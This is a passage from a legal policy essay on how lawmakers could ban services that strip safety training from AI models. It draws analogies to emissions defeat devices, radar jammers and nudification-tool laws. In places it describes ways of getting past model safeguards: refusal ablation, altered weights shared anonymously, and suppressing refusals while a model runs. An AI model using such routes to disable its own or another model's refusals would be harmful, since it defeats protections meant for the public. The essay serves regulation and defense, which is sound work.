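- Replies to customers. An inspector could ask the support desk whether the model will write ransomware.
- Internal messages and earlier versions of the website. The statute should allow old advertising as evidence for as long as the seller offers substantially the same product.

A marketing test would probably be enough against Abliteration, which has already published a lot of marketing material. It would be much less useful against a new company that took legal advice before publishing any.

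The test can also discourage sellers from warning customers that a model has lost its safety training. Customers need this warning, especially if they plan to build the model into a product for the public, but sellers will leave it out if it counts as promotion. A drafter could exempt neutral statements that a model has been altered, but DeAlignAI could then describe its download in the same neutral terms. The better solution is to let such a statement prove that the seller knew about the alteration, without treating it as promotion.

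Grokster's software was free, so a marketing test can cover free products if "market" includes describing them to the public. The test could then cover DeAlignAI's claim that its model refuses nothing, and the Heretic project's description of its software as a tool for removing censorship from models. But free tools do not depend on advertising. Someone can post altered weights under a string of letters and numbers, with no description, and share the link in a private chat. A pure marketing test would not cover that person, even if thousands of people downloaded the file.

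## Effect tests and the emissions defeat device precedent

An effect test bases liability on what a product mainly does once installed and whether the supplier knows it. It would cover someone who posts altered weights for a model that complies with dangerous requests, even if they include no description and so haven't promoted that use. The best precedent is section 203(a)(3) of the US Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. 7522). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used it against companies that sell software for switching off the pollution controls on diesel trucks, without having to prove that the sellers intended to increase pollution.

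### The two bans in section 203(a)(3)

Vehicle makers must certify that new models meet federal emissions standards, and they use filters, catalysts and engine software to meet them. Section 203(a)(3) protects this equipment in two ways. Paragraph (A) bans tampering, which means nobody may remove or disable the equipment before the vehicle reaches its first owner, or knowingly do so afterwards. The ban applies even to people working on their own trucks, so the AI equivalent would ban people from altering models privately, which an anti-trafficking rule does not cover.

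Paragraph (B) bans making, selling, offering or installing what regulators call a defeat device. The fullest judicial interpretation is the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a vehicle's diagnostic port, together with a phone app and cloud storage. Drivers used these to download "tunes", software written by outside technicians that reprograms the engine's computer. Many were "delete tunes", which turn off emissions controls. The government sued in March 2021, and the appeals court had to decide only whether the government's allegations, if true, amounted to a violation. The parties disputed three of the four elements.

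EZ Lynk argued that its system was an accessory, like a satellite navigation device, rather than a part or component. The court replied that the statute covers any part "intended for use with" a vehicle as well as parts of the vehicle itself. The trial court had dismissed the claim against a sister company that sold only the plug-in device, because the device could not defeat emissions controls without the rest of the system.

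The part must have "a principal effect" of bypassing or disabling emissions equipment. The word "a" means that a part can have several principal effects, and the court cited dictionaries that define "principal" as "most important or considerable". The court looked at what happened in customers' trucks, although EZ Lynk said its system did nothing to emissions without other people's tunes. Drivers had written hundreds of posts about deleting their emissions controls, and other businesses, including a co-founder's repair company, sold the system bundled with delete tunes for $1,349 or more. Over three months in 2017, the government had found more than 50 advertisements, in over twenty states, for trucks whose controls had been deleted with EZ Lynk. In 1987, a parts-industry representative had warned Congress that sellers could not weigh a part's illegal uses against its legitimate ones, and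 had asked for an intent requirement, which Congress did not add.

The part must defeat something that the manufacturer installed to comply with Clean Air Act regulations. Nobody disputed this element in *EZ Lynk*, but it is the hardest one to apply to AI.

The knowledge element requires that the seller knew or should have known that people were buying or using the part for that purpose. EZ Lynk's support staff had allegedly helped drivers install delete tunes, and its representatives had "loved" Facebook posts celebrating the results. The court attributed these employees' knowledge to the company.

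### Section 230

The trial court had dismissed the case in 2024 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes EZ Lynk as a type of app store. Outside technicians wrote the delete tunes in it.

The Second Circuit reversed because a service loses Section 230 protection if it directly and materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. According to the complaint, EZ Lynk had tested its system with one maker of delete tunes about two years before launch, ran its Facebook support group jointly with that maker, and had collaborated with another. The court inferred that EZ Lynk had sought out these companies so that their tunes would work on its system. It did not decide whether software counts as "information" under Section 230,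 but it noted that two other appeals courts had treated software that way.

Abliteration would gain little from Section 230, since it alters its models itself. Hugging Face has a much better claim to protection for DeAlignAI's upload, because the Second Circuit treats a failure to remove other people's content as a typical publisher's decision. AllModels, the router, has a stronger claim than Abliteration but a weaker one than Hugging Face. It did not alter the models, but it selects the hosts and sells access under a name that advertises the alteration. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so its protection matters mainly for civil penalties and state statutes. Congress could settle whether these services are protected by writing an exception to Section 230 into the new law.

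### Penalties, settlements and the diesel estimate

The Act caps civil penalties for each part sold and each vehicle tampered with. Congress originally set the caps at $2,500 per part and $25,000 per vehicle for tampering by a manufacturer or dealer. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* gives $4,527 and $45,268, but these figures appear to be old. By January 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the caps to $5,911 and $59,114. A hosted AI service does not sell parts, so an AI statute would need a different unit, such as each customer.

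In practice, companies have paid a tiny fraction of the maximum. EPA reports that Rudy's Performance Parts and its owner, Aaron Rudolf, agreed to pay a $7 million civil penalty for selling or installing more than 250,000 defeat devices between 2014 and 2019. That is less than $28 per device, while even the original maximum of $2,500 per device would have allowed a penalty of more than $625 million. Punch It Performance, a small Florida company, settled in 2020 for $850,000 after EPA reduced the penalty because the defendants could not afford more. CleanTechnica's *Diesel Cheating May Involve Millions Of Pickup Trucks* (2020) reports that the defendants planned to raise the money by selling houses bought with their profits.

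These cases belonged to a national enforcement initiative that EPA ran from 2020 to 2023. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) tried to measure the extent of tampering by combining evidence from the agency's civil investigations. According to DieselNet (2020), the study drew on about five years of investigations and covered pickups with a gross weight rating of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds that had been tampered with after 2009 and before 2020. The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions* adds that the evidence included sales records, site inspections and interviews, and that the study counted trucks fitted with devices for a "full delete" of the emissions controls.

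EPA estimated that more than 550,000 diesel trucks had their emissions controls disabled, about 15% of those sold with the controls, and that this released over 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides. The study did not inspect a random sample of trucks, and it missed sellers that EPA had never investigated, so the true number was probably higher. Selling defeat devices was illegal throughout the period, but EPA began treating these sellers as a national priority only afterwards, so the figure mostly reflects a ban with little enforcement. An AI regulator could build a similar estimate from sales records, but it would miss free downloads.

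### The 2026 retreat

Federal enforcement has since largely collapsed. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) explains that the Clean Air Act's vehicle provisions carry only civil penalties. Prosecutors therefore brought criminal charges under section 113(c)(2)(C), which punishes people who knowingly tamper with a monitoring device that the Act requires someone to maintain. They argued that a truck's onboard diagnostic system is such a device, and that deleting the emissions controls also requires reprogramming that system.

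Tracy Coiteux, who owned an auto body shop, was convicted on this theory. In July 2025 she argued on appeal that the Act does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software. Justice Department officials accepted the argument before the Ninth Circuit had ruled on it. On January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to stop bringing these charges and to drop the pending ones. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, based on a copy of his memo, reports that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations, and that EPA's career lawyers disagreed with the legal theory. In *United States v. Tracy Coiteux*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed twelve counts against her at the government's request and barred prosecutors from bringing them again.

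President Trump went further by pardoning people in Clean Air Act cases. In November 2025 he pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. According to Fortune (2026), he pardoned nine more people in July 2026, days after he told the EPA in a signed memo that Americans can fix their vehicles as they see fit. The Drive lists Aaron Rudolf among the nine. Lawyers for Rudolf's company at Sidley (2026) announced that a court had ended the company's probation in March and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines.

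The civil ban remains in force. The Justice Department said it might still seek civil penalties when it ended the criminal cases, according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. But on July 10, 2026, it joined EZ Lynk in asking the court to end the best-known civil case, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight* (2026). No court decided whether EZ Lynk had broken the law. Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* that public health advocates were alarmed, while people in the industry said truckers and parts makers had needed clearer rules. SEMA (2026), the parts makers' trade association, applauded the January decision but warned its members that a later administration could take a different view before the time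 limit for bringing cases expires.

Coiteux's lawyers exploited prosecutors' reliance on a provision written for something else. A new statute can avoid that weakness by stating its own criminal penalties, though it cannot prevent pardons or make an unwilling administration enforce it.

### Applying the test to safety removal

An effect clause for AI could keep the structure of the intent clause and replace purpose with effect:

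> No person shall offer to the public or provide (a) a product or service, knowing that a principal effect of the product or service is to remove a covered safeguard; or (b) a model, or access to a model, knowing that a principal effect of an earlier alteration to the model was to remove a covered safeguard.

Part (b) refers to the effect of the alteration because the effect of the whole model is the wrong measure. Customers probably use Abliteration's model mostly for ordinary coding and writing, just as the owner of a pickup with its emissions controls removed mostly uses it to carry things. The alteration's effect is much clearer, since Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 found that refusal ablation did little except remove refusals.

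This clause would cover Abliteration regardless of what its website said, and anyone who knowingly posted altered weights under a meaningless name. It would also cover a seller who passed off safety removal as security training, if the seller knew the refusals were gone. A company that rents out computers would not be liable under the clause merely because a customer used them to alter a model.

Evidence about altered models should be easier to collect than evidence about trucks was. *DOJ Orders Apple, Google to Hand Over OBDII App User Data* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the government subpoenaed Apple and Google for information on at least 100,000 people who had downloaded EZ Lynk's app, because it needed to show what customers had done with the company's system. Many of those people may have used the system only to diagnose faults or manage a fleet. EZ Lynk says it defeated the attempt in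 court. A regulator can measure what an altered model does by sending it test questions, without identifying any customers.

The same approach is harder on companies that remove refusals by accident. A company might only want to train its model to answer medical exam questions, but Cao and colleagues found that harmless training can leave a model complying with most harmful requests. A loss on that scale is "considerable", so a court could call it a principal effect. Changing "a principal effect" to "the principal effect" would protect the company, but a removal service could then add some training in hacking and argue that this was the main effect.

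The knowledge requirement is the better way to protect a company that removes safety training by accident. Under the Clean Air Act's "should know" standard, any fine-tuner that failed to test its model would risk liability, because the research on accidental loss of safety training is public. The AI clause therefore requires actual knowledge. A removal service could not escape liability by refusing to test, because courts generally treat deliberate avoidance of an obvious fact as knowledge.

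A legislature that prefers a "should know" standard for civil penalties could borrow from EPA's enforcement policy, updated in late 2020. EPA generally does not pursue a seller who has a documented, reasonable basis, such as emissions test results, for believing that a part does not increase pollution. An AI version would protect a fine-tuner who tested the finished model and found its refusals on the listed hazards largely intact. The Act also permits a mechanic to disable emissions equipment temporarily during a repair if it works properly afterwards. An AI law could similarly allow a fine-tuner to weaken a model's refusals during training if the fine-tuner restores them before supplying the model to anyone.

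### Race cars and security testing

Sellers of delete tunes have often labelled them for racing or off-road use only, much as services that remove safety training advertise to red teams. The Clean Air Act defines a motor vehicle as one designed to carry people or property on a street or highway, so a car built for the track needs no emissions controls. The dispute is over road cars that owners convert into race cars.

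EPA has maintained that a certified road car remains a motor vehicle after it is converted for racing, because the definition depends on the car's design, not its use. In 2015 it proposed writing this view into its regulations. SEMA objected that much amateur racing depends on converted cars, and in 2016 EPA withdrew the wording but kept its view. Supporters of racing introduced a bill to legalise conversions, the RPM Act, but successive Congresses did not pass it. In 2021 a federal court in Arizona accepted EPA's reading in a case against Gear Box Z, a parts seller.

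Both sides had a reasonable point. Amateur racers were doing something most people regard as harmless, and few could afford a car built for the track. But delete tunes work just as well on the road, and the government's complaint against EZ Lynk cited posts from drivers who used them for everyday driving.

If an AI statute followed EPA's approach, a security firm could use a model built without refusals from the start but could not buy an altered GLM-5.3. That would favor Google, which can build its own security model, over a small testing firm. If the statute followed the racers' approach and exempted models used only for testing, any customer could claim to be a tester. This exemption would be harder to enforce than one for race vehicles, because police can notice a pickup with number plates and no emissions controls on a public road, but they can't see whether an altered model is running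 in a laboratory or in a criminal's apartment.

The Act's research exemption is a better example for drafters. EPA may exempt new vehicles for research, studies, training or national security, on conditions it sets. A similar AI exemption would apply to a named recipient with a stated project, and a "for red-teaming only" label would not be enough. Congress should also write the exemption into the statute at the start, since racers and EPA were still arguing about conversions decades after the ban took effect.

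### The missing baseline

The biggest difference between trucks and models is that the law requires emissions controls on trucks. Paragraph (B) protects only equipment that a manufacturer installed to comply with federal regulations. No American law requires developers to train refusals into the weights they release, so a clause that copied this condition would not protect that training.

A drafter can delete the condition, as the clause above does, but the ban is then harder to justify. Z.ai could release its next model with no safety training, and Abliteration could lawfully sell access to it, even though selling an equally dangerous altered GLM-5.3 would be a violation. Truck makers cannot legally omit emissions controls, so the law treats a truck built without them as harshly as one that lost them later.

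Developers would also decide how much the ban covered. A list of hazards would not ensure that a developer trained its model to refuse help with all of them. If a developer trained its model to refuse help with biological weapons but not with hacking, a removal service could lawfully make the model more willing to write malware.

The harm from removing safety training is also harder to measure than with emissions. The EPA could call 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides "excess" because federal standards limit truck emissions. An AI regulator could show that a model's refusal rate had fallen sharply, but not that the law required any particular rate.

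Supporters of a ban can answer that section 1201 also protects voluntary safeguards. No law makes film studios encrypt DVDs, but selling a tool that breaks the encryption is illegal. This is a good answer, and a ban on safety removal would have practical value as long as developers such as Z.ai and Meta keep training their models to refuse harmful requests. But studios encrypt films to protect their own sales, so Congress could expect them to continue. A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose by stopping safety training, and it might do less of it if its customers complained about the ban.

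A mandatory baseline would remove most of these objections. Congress could require that, before release, any open-weight model above a set level of danger refuse, say, 90% of requests in each listed category. A ban on removing safety training would then protect a public standard, as the ban on defeat devices does, and nobody could avoid it by starting from a version that had never had safety training.

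Such a law would regulate every developer of a capable open-weight model and would probably end the release of capable base models, which researchers use. Foreign developers could ignore it unless American hosting sites had to check what they distributed. Congress would also have to decide whether the refusals must survive tampering. EPA requires engine makers to limit how easily people can adjust settings that affect emissions, but safety training is easy to strip, so a strict durability rule could amount to a ban on releasing such weights. If the standard applied only to the model as released, developers could meet it, but the law would have to rely on the removal ban to prevent later stripping.

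A baseline can also become less effective while the official limit stays the same. Many diesel trucks need a fluid that helps break down nitrogen oxides, and under existing rules the engine loses power if the driver lets the fluid run out. In July 2026 EPA proposed to end these power cuts. In *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), NRDC and seven other groups object that drivers would have little reason to refill the tank, and that a truck without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much nitrogen oxides as one with it. They estimate that if 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, those vehicles would emit an extra 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides between 2027 and 2055. The groups chose the 2% figure as an illustration, but the power cut plainly makes many drivers comply.

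A less demanding law would record each model's safeguards without requiring any. When an agency added a model to the law's list of covered models, it would test the original and publish its refusal rate for each hazard. The ban would protect refusals at that level. Courts and fine-tuners could compare an altered copy with the published rates, and developers could still release base models. But Z.ai could also still release a model that refused nothing, and the law would then have no safeguard to protect.

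## Capability bans and the radar jammer precedent

A capability ban prohibits a thing for what it can do, regardless of the seller's intent or the buyer's use, so it could cover even a model released without safeguards. US law bans signal jammers in roughly this way. These radio devices block or confuse other signals, such as phone calls, GPS or police radar, and an American shop can't sell one even to a customer with a good reason to want it.

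### The jammer statutes

The jammer ban comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces. Section 301 requires anyone operating a radio transmitter to have a licence or other authorisation. Section 302a lets the FCC regulate the manufacture, import, sale and use of devices "capable of emitting radio frequency energy" strongly enough to cause harmful interference (OpenJurist, *47 USC 302a*). Section 333 forbids wilful or malicious interference with authorised radio communications.

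Under the FCC's marketing rules, a company must get a transmitter authorised before selling it, and no transmitter may cause harmful interference. Jammers are designed to cause interference, so they can never be authorised. The FCC (2020) warns that there is no exemption for use in a home, business, classroom or vehicle, and that local police have no independent authority to use jammers. The ban applies regardless of purpose, so a theatre owner may not use a jammer even to silence phones during a play.

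The jammer ban depends on design as well as capability. A badly made baby monitor can also cause interference, but the FCC distinguishes it from a jammer partly by what each is designed to do. An AI statute that covered every model "capable of" helping with a crime would need a similar limit, because any good general-purpose model can help with some crime.

U.S. Congress (1968) exempted carriers that merely transport the devices, goods made solely for export, electric utilities' own equipment and devices for the federal government. The carrier and government exemptions would suit an AI statute, but the export exemption would not. A customer in Brazil can use an altered model to attack a computer in Ohio, whereas a jammer shipped to Brazil cannot block phones in Ohio.

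### *Rocky Mountain Radar v. FCC*

A police radar gun sends radio waves towards a car and measures its speed from how the car's movement changes the reflection. In the 1990s a company called Rocky Mountain Radar sold the Spirit II, which it said made a car "electronically invisible" to police radar. The device received the radar signal, mixed it with noise and sent the mixture back to interfere with the gun's reading. In February 1997 the FCC told the company to stop selling it. The company complied but challenged the decision.

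It argued that the Spirit II was passive. The FCC's rules applied to devices that "generate" radio energy, and the Spirit II had no radio-frequency energy source of its own. It only reflected and changed the police gun's signal. One laboratory had tested the device and found that it emitted nothing.

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997) replied that the laboratory had tested the jammer without aiming any radar at it. In normal use, the jammer converted energy from the police radar signal into a different signal and transmitted that, so the energy's outside source didn't matter.

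The company lost again in the Tenth Circuit. In *Rocky Mountain Radar, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), Judge McKay considered only whether the FCC's reading of its own rule was plainly wrong. He found that it was not, because one dictionary meaning of "generate" is "propagate" and a broad reading served the Act's aim of controlling interference. The company might do better today, because in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court told judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is still ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it themselves.

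A removal service could make a similar argument. It can leave Z.ai's weights unchanged and suppress the internal patterns that produce refusals while the model is running, then say that it supplies the original model and has altered nothing. An AI statute should close this gap by defining alteration to include changes to a model's internal processing during use.

The same company was back in court a decade later over two newer jammers. TV Technology's *FCC Issues Fine Over Police Radar Jammer* reports that the company had obtained FCC certification by describing the devices as radar detectors, while also advertising them as "scramblers". The FCC imposed a $25,000 penalty. The company pointed to a road test in which a police radar gun had correctly read the speed of a car equipped with a jammer. The Fifth Circuit upheld the penalty in *Radar Solutions, Ltd. v. The United States Federal Communications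 Commission* (2010). It held that the penalty stood whether or not the jammers worked, because the owner had admitted that they mixed the radar signal with another and sent back the result.

The decision is unpublished, so it has little force as precedent, but it shows that the rule is easy to enforce because the FCC doesn't have to prove that a jammer works. An AI statute could not omit this requirement, because the case for banning a model by its capability depends entirely on what the model can do.

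### Detectors and laser jammers

A radar detector also helps drivers avoid speeding tickets, but it only receives signals and warns the driver. The FCC therefore does not ban detectors, and they are lawful in private cars in every state except Virginia.

Some police forces measure speed with lasers instead. A laser jammer detects the laser pulses and sends back its own, so it does much the same job as a radar jammer. The difference is one of frequency. The FCC's rules define radio energy as anything between 9 kHz and 3,000,000 MHz, and the upper limit is 3 × 10^12 cycles per second. Police lasers typically use infrared light with a wavelength of about 904 nanometres. Dividing the speed of light by the wavelength gives the frequency:

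(3 × 10^8) / (9.04 × 10^-7) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 cycles per second

That is about 110 times the limit, so the radio rules do not apply.

| Device | What it does | Federal radio law | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar jammer | Sends back an altered radio signal | Banned | Some states ban it too |
| Radar detector | Receives radio signals only | Allowed | Lawful in most states |
| Laser jammer | Sends out infrared light | Not covered | Varies by state |

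Whether federal law bans a jammer depends on whether it interferes with radio signals. This makes the law predictable, but it treats radar and laser jammers differently because laser jammers use light, even though both serve the same purpose. California avoids this problem by defining the banned devices by their function. Its vehicle code bars drivers from equipping a car with any device that can interfere with radar, laser or other electronic means the police use to measure speed.

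An AI statute that banned refusal ablation by name would have the same weakness as the federal radio rules, because sellers could switch to fine-tuning or a newer method. The statute should describe the result instead, as California's jammer law does. A paper that explains refusal ablation is more like a radar detector than a jammer, since it may help someone evade a safeguard but doesn't disable one.

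### Penalties and continuing sales

The FCC's largest jammer penalty was against C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese manufacturer and online retailer. FCC (2016) announced a fine of $34,912,500 for marketing 285 models to American consumers, some of which the company had falsely described as FCC-approved. Kelley Drye's *FCC Proposes Record $34 Million Fine for Marketing Illegal Signal Jammers* explains that the FCC counted each model as one violation and applied the maximum of $122,500 to each. FCC staff had posed as customers and bought ten devices.

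The company had neither replied nor paid the fine by May 2016. Marcus Spectrum's *Jammer Enforcement Actions at FCC* had predicted in 2014 that it would probably never pay. According to the order, which ChrisSmolinski copied to a radio hobbyists' forum in *$35 million dollar fine for selling cell phone jammers*, the FCC asked the Chinese authorities four times to confirm delivery of the legal papers and never received confirmation. The case still had some effect, because the company began telling visitors to one of its websites that the order system would exclude US addresses.

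Penalties on users are much smaller, but the FCC has a better chance of collecting them. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2014) proposed a $48,000 penalty for Jason Humphreys, a Florida man who ran a phone jammer in his car on his daily commute for up to two years. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2013) proposed more than $100,000 for an Alabama business that imported five jammers and used several of them for over two years. An anti-trafficking rule for AI would have no equivalent penalties, since it would not cover private use.

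The FCC has also pursued small sellers. In October 2012 its staff spent two weeks under cover on Craigslist, targeted 23 advertisements, and cited at least six people, according to In Compliance's *Enforcement Bureau takes action against online sale of jamming equipment*. In Compliance's *FCC targets illegal jamming devices sold online* describes an action against 20 online retailers over more than 200 types of jamming device.

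Criminals can still get jammers despite the federal ban. *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (Gomez, 2025) reports that burglars were using Wi-Fi jammers to disable security cameras and alarms, and that Indiana had just passed its own ban. The statement does not show how many sellers remain or how many sales the federal ban has prevented. A good recent count of online listings would help, but there does not seem to be one.

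### The prison exception

On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted unanimously to let state prisons apply for permission to jam smuggled phones, which inmates have used to arrange drug deals, violence and escapes. 1290 WJNO's *FCC Approves State Prison Cellphone Jamming To Curb Contraband* (2026) reports that each prison must show in its application that the jamming will not disrupt lawful service outside the prison.

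The FCC could not simply grant this exception. Its staff had consistently read section 333 as barring state prisons from jamming, as the FCC's *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2025) acknowledges, and prison officials had asked Congress to change the law. According to Neenan's *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (2026), the FCC instead created a new category of unauthorised signals that includes contraband phones. Section 333 protects only authorised communications, so jamming those phones no longer violates it. Filter's *FCC Moves Forward With Prison Cell Phone Signal-Jamming* calls this a legal loophole.

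Critics also had a practical objection. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026) that jamming may look cheap only because law-abiding third parties bear the burden. Experience abroad partly supports this. New Zealand removed a prison system that had interfered with officers' safety alarms, and people living near urban prisons in Argentina, Brazil and Chile have had trouble with their calls. Australia, however, has used prison jammers for years after successful trials.

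State prisons waited many years for an exception, although they had a plausible case. A capability ban on AI models would probably produce similar requests much sooner, from hospitals, security firms and state governments. The statute should let an agency grant exemptions openly, with conditions, so that the agency doesn't have to redefine what the law protects.

### How altered models differ from jammers

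The FCC can impose a flat ban on jammers partly because, as it said in the C.T.S. order, they have "no lawful consumer use". Altered models have many lawful uses, from ordinary coding to authorised security testing, so a flat ban on them would burden lawful users far more than the jammer ban does.

Jammers are also physical goods, so customs officers can seize them at the border, and a seller has to make and ship one for each customer. Altered weights can be downloaded from abroad, and a single uploaded copy can supply everyone.

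Jammers and altered models also cause harm differently. A jammer blocks other people's signals as soon as someone switches it on, and may stop a stranger from calling an ambulance. The radio spectrum is a shared resource that the government licenses, so the jammer's user takes something others have a right to use. Unless it produces child sexual abuse material, an altered model generally harms nobody until a person acts on its answers or connects it to tools that act for them.

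### When a capability ban would be defensible

These differences rule out a capability ban on altered models in general, but they would matter less for a model that gave real help with weapons capable of killing thousands of people. A legislature would first need to measure how much the model adds to what people can already do without it. Giving two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, one that requires the skills a weapon-maker would need, would be a better test than checking whether the model gives a detailed answer to a frightening question, which is not enough. One group would have the altered model, and the other would have a search engine and ordinary AI models.

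Suppose 15 of 100 people succeed with the altered model and 5 of 100 without it. The measured gain is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 8.2 points

The true gain could be from about 2 to 18 points. A result this uncertain would justify a larger trial and perhaps a temporary restriction, but it is weak evidence for a permanent ban. The agency would also have to repeat the test as ordinary models improved, because the altered model's advantage over them might disappear.

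The possible harm must also be severe enough to justify acting before anyone misuses the model. Imagine a service with 100,000 customers, where access to the model adds a one-in-ten-million chance per customer each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is

100,000 × (1/10,000,000) × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year

Nobody can estimate such a small probability well, but the example shows why a rare misuse can matter. If the same customers had the same chance of stealing someone's passwords, there would be one theft every hundred years, which ordinary criminal law could deal with.

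A capability ban is workable only if the capability has few enough lawful users for exemptions to cover them. This is plausible for biological weapons, where the main lawful users are government laboratories and a limited number of researchers, but not for hacking, because thousands of security testers need the same skills as attackers. A ban is also easier to defend when the product has few other uses, as with Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which make fake nude images of real people.

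Removal services could comply with a narrow ban by keeping a model's refusals about biological weapons and removing the rest. This should be feasible for a hosted service, since Abliteration says it already keeps a few limits. Keeping those refusals is much less reassuring when the weights are downloadable, because anyone who downloads them can remove the remaining refusals.

That problem extends to the original model. Removing safety training adds no dangerous knowledge, so a ban based on what the weights can do would cover Z.ai's release as well as Abliteration's copy. Congress could limit the ban to models that comply with dangerous requests, but anyone with the original could still produce such a model cheaply. A legislature that considers a capability too dangerous to sell therefore also has to decide whether developers may release weights that contain it. It has to decide before the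 release, while a ban can still keep copies scarce. The public case against GLM-5.3 is mainly about hacking, so it does not yet justify a ban of this kind.

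## AI laws that already ban a type of tool or alteration

Several legislatures have banned AI tools that make specific kinds of harmful output, chiefly fake nude images of real people and images of child sexual abuse. Other laws protect the labels that mark content as AI-made. These laws are closer to a law on removing safety training, because they penalise people for disabling a safeguard that someone else built in.

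### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota's HF 1606 as the first American law against providing nudification tools. Digital Policy Alert's *Minnesota Act prohibiting access to nudification technology* reports that Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, 2026. It took effect on August 1.

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image or video, or nudify one on the user's behalf. The ban applies when the result shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show, and looks real enough to convince a reasonable person. A separate provision bans anyone from advertising or promoting these services, whether or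 not they run one.

It is unclear whether the main ban applies to how a tool is used or to what it is capable of. If "to nudify" describes what the user does, nobody breaks the law until a user makes an image. If it describes what the tool is for, each download is a violation, even if the customer never opens the app. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the state's House of Representatives, describes the law as prohibiting "access, download, or use of nudification technology", which fits the second reading.

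Critics object that the law applies regardless of intent or consent. A company with a general image generator and good filters could break the law whenever a user tricks the filters, although a court might read "allow" as requiring some knowledge. An app's owner would also break it by letting an adult performer make a nude image of herself. The law has no exemption for testing either, so a company that hires outsiders to try to beat its filters takes a legal risk. xAI has sued to stop the law.

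The one exemption covers tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial skill and judgment by a human creator. It probably protects ordinary photo editors such as Photoshop. The drafter of an AI statute could use the same test to separate Heretic, which anyone can run, from the research code that accompanies a paper on refusal ablation. But the exemption would shrink over time, because the skill must be human and research code could lose its protection once a coding agent can run it for a beginner.

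A person shown in a fake image can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. That unit does not work for free software. Heretic's creator counts 13 million downloads, for which the maximum would be

13,000,000 × $500,000 = $6.5 trillion

No court would order the maximum penalty, and because it is so far above any plausible penalty, it gives sellers little idea of what they risk. A cap per product or per day would be more credible.

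### Britain's two offences

Britain's Parliament created two offences in 2026. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the term covers both downloadable weights and hosted access. The maximum sentence is five years. The section applies to England and Wales, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the government decided to create equivalent offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Section 72 had not come into force by late July 2026.

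The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets conduct that resembles safety-removal fine-tuning. The government's factsheet describes offenders who train off-the-shelf image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material, found one webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Before the Act, British law banned the images but not the models used to make them.

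Section 72 uses an intent test, set out in the words "made or adapted for use". The government says in the factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers, but the section does not expressly exempt them, so their protection depends on those words. The developer of an ordinary image generator did not make it for that use, even if offenders misuse it. A supplier can commit the offence without sharing the maker's purpose. Once the prosecutor has shown that purpose, the supplier's only defence is to prove that they did not know of it and had no cause to suspect it. The intent clause modelled on section 1201 is less strict because it requires the prosecutor to prove knowledge.

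The other offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers making, adapting or supplying nudification tools. It has been in force since June 29, 2026, and carries up to three years in prison. According to the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), ministers added it partly in response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin.

Section 99 has a better test for purpose. A person supplies a thing for use as a nudification tool if "a reasonable person" would think so in all the circumstances. Those circumstances presumably include the thing's design, name, advertising and customers, so a seller would gain little by rewriting its website. The FDA infers intended use from similar evidence.

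A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted. In a law on safety removal, the same defence would let a hosted service cite its identity checks, monitoring and account closures. Abliteration would probably fail today because it has no robust identity checks and retains no queries, but it could change both. DeAlignAI would struggle to use the defence because it can do nothing about a copy once someone has downloaded it. The defence would give sellers a strong reason to vet customers without requiring a licensing agency.

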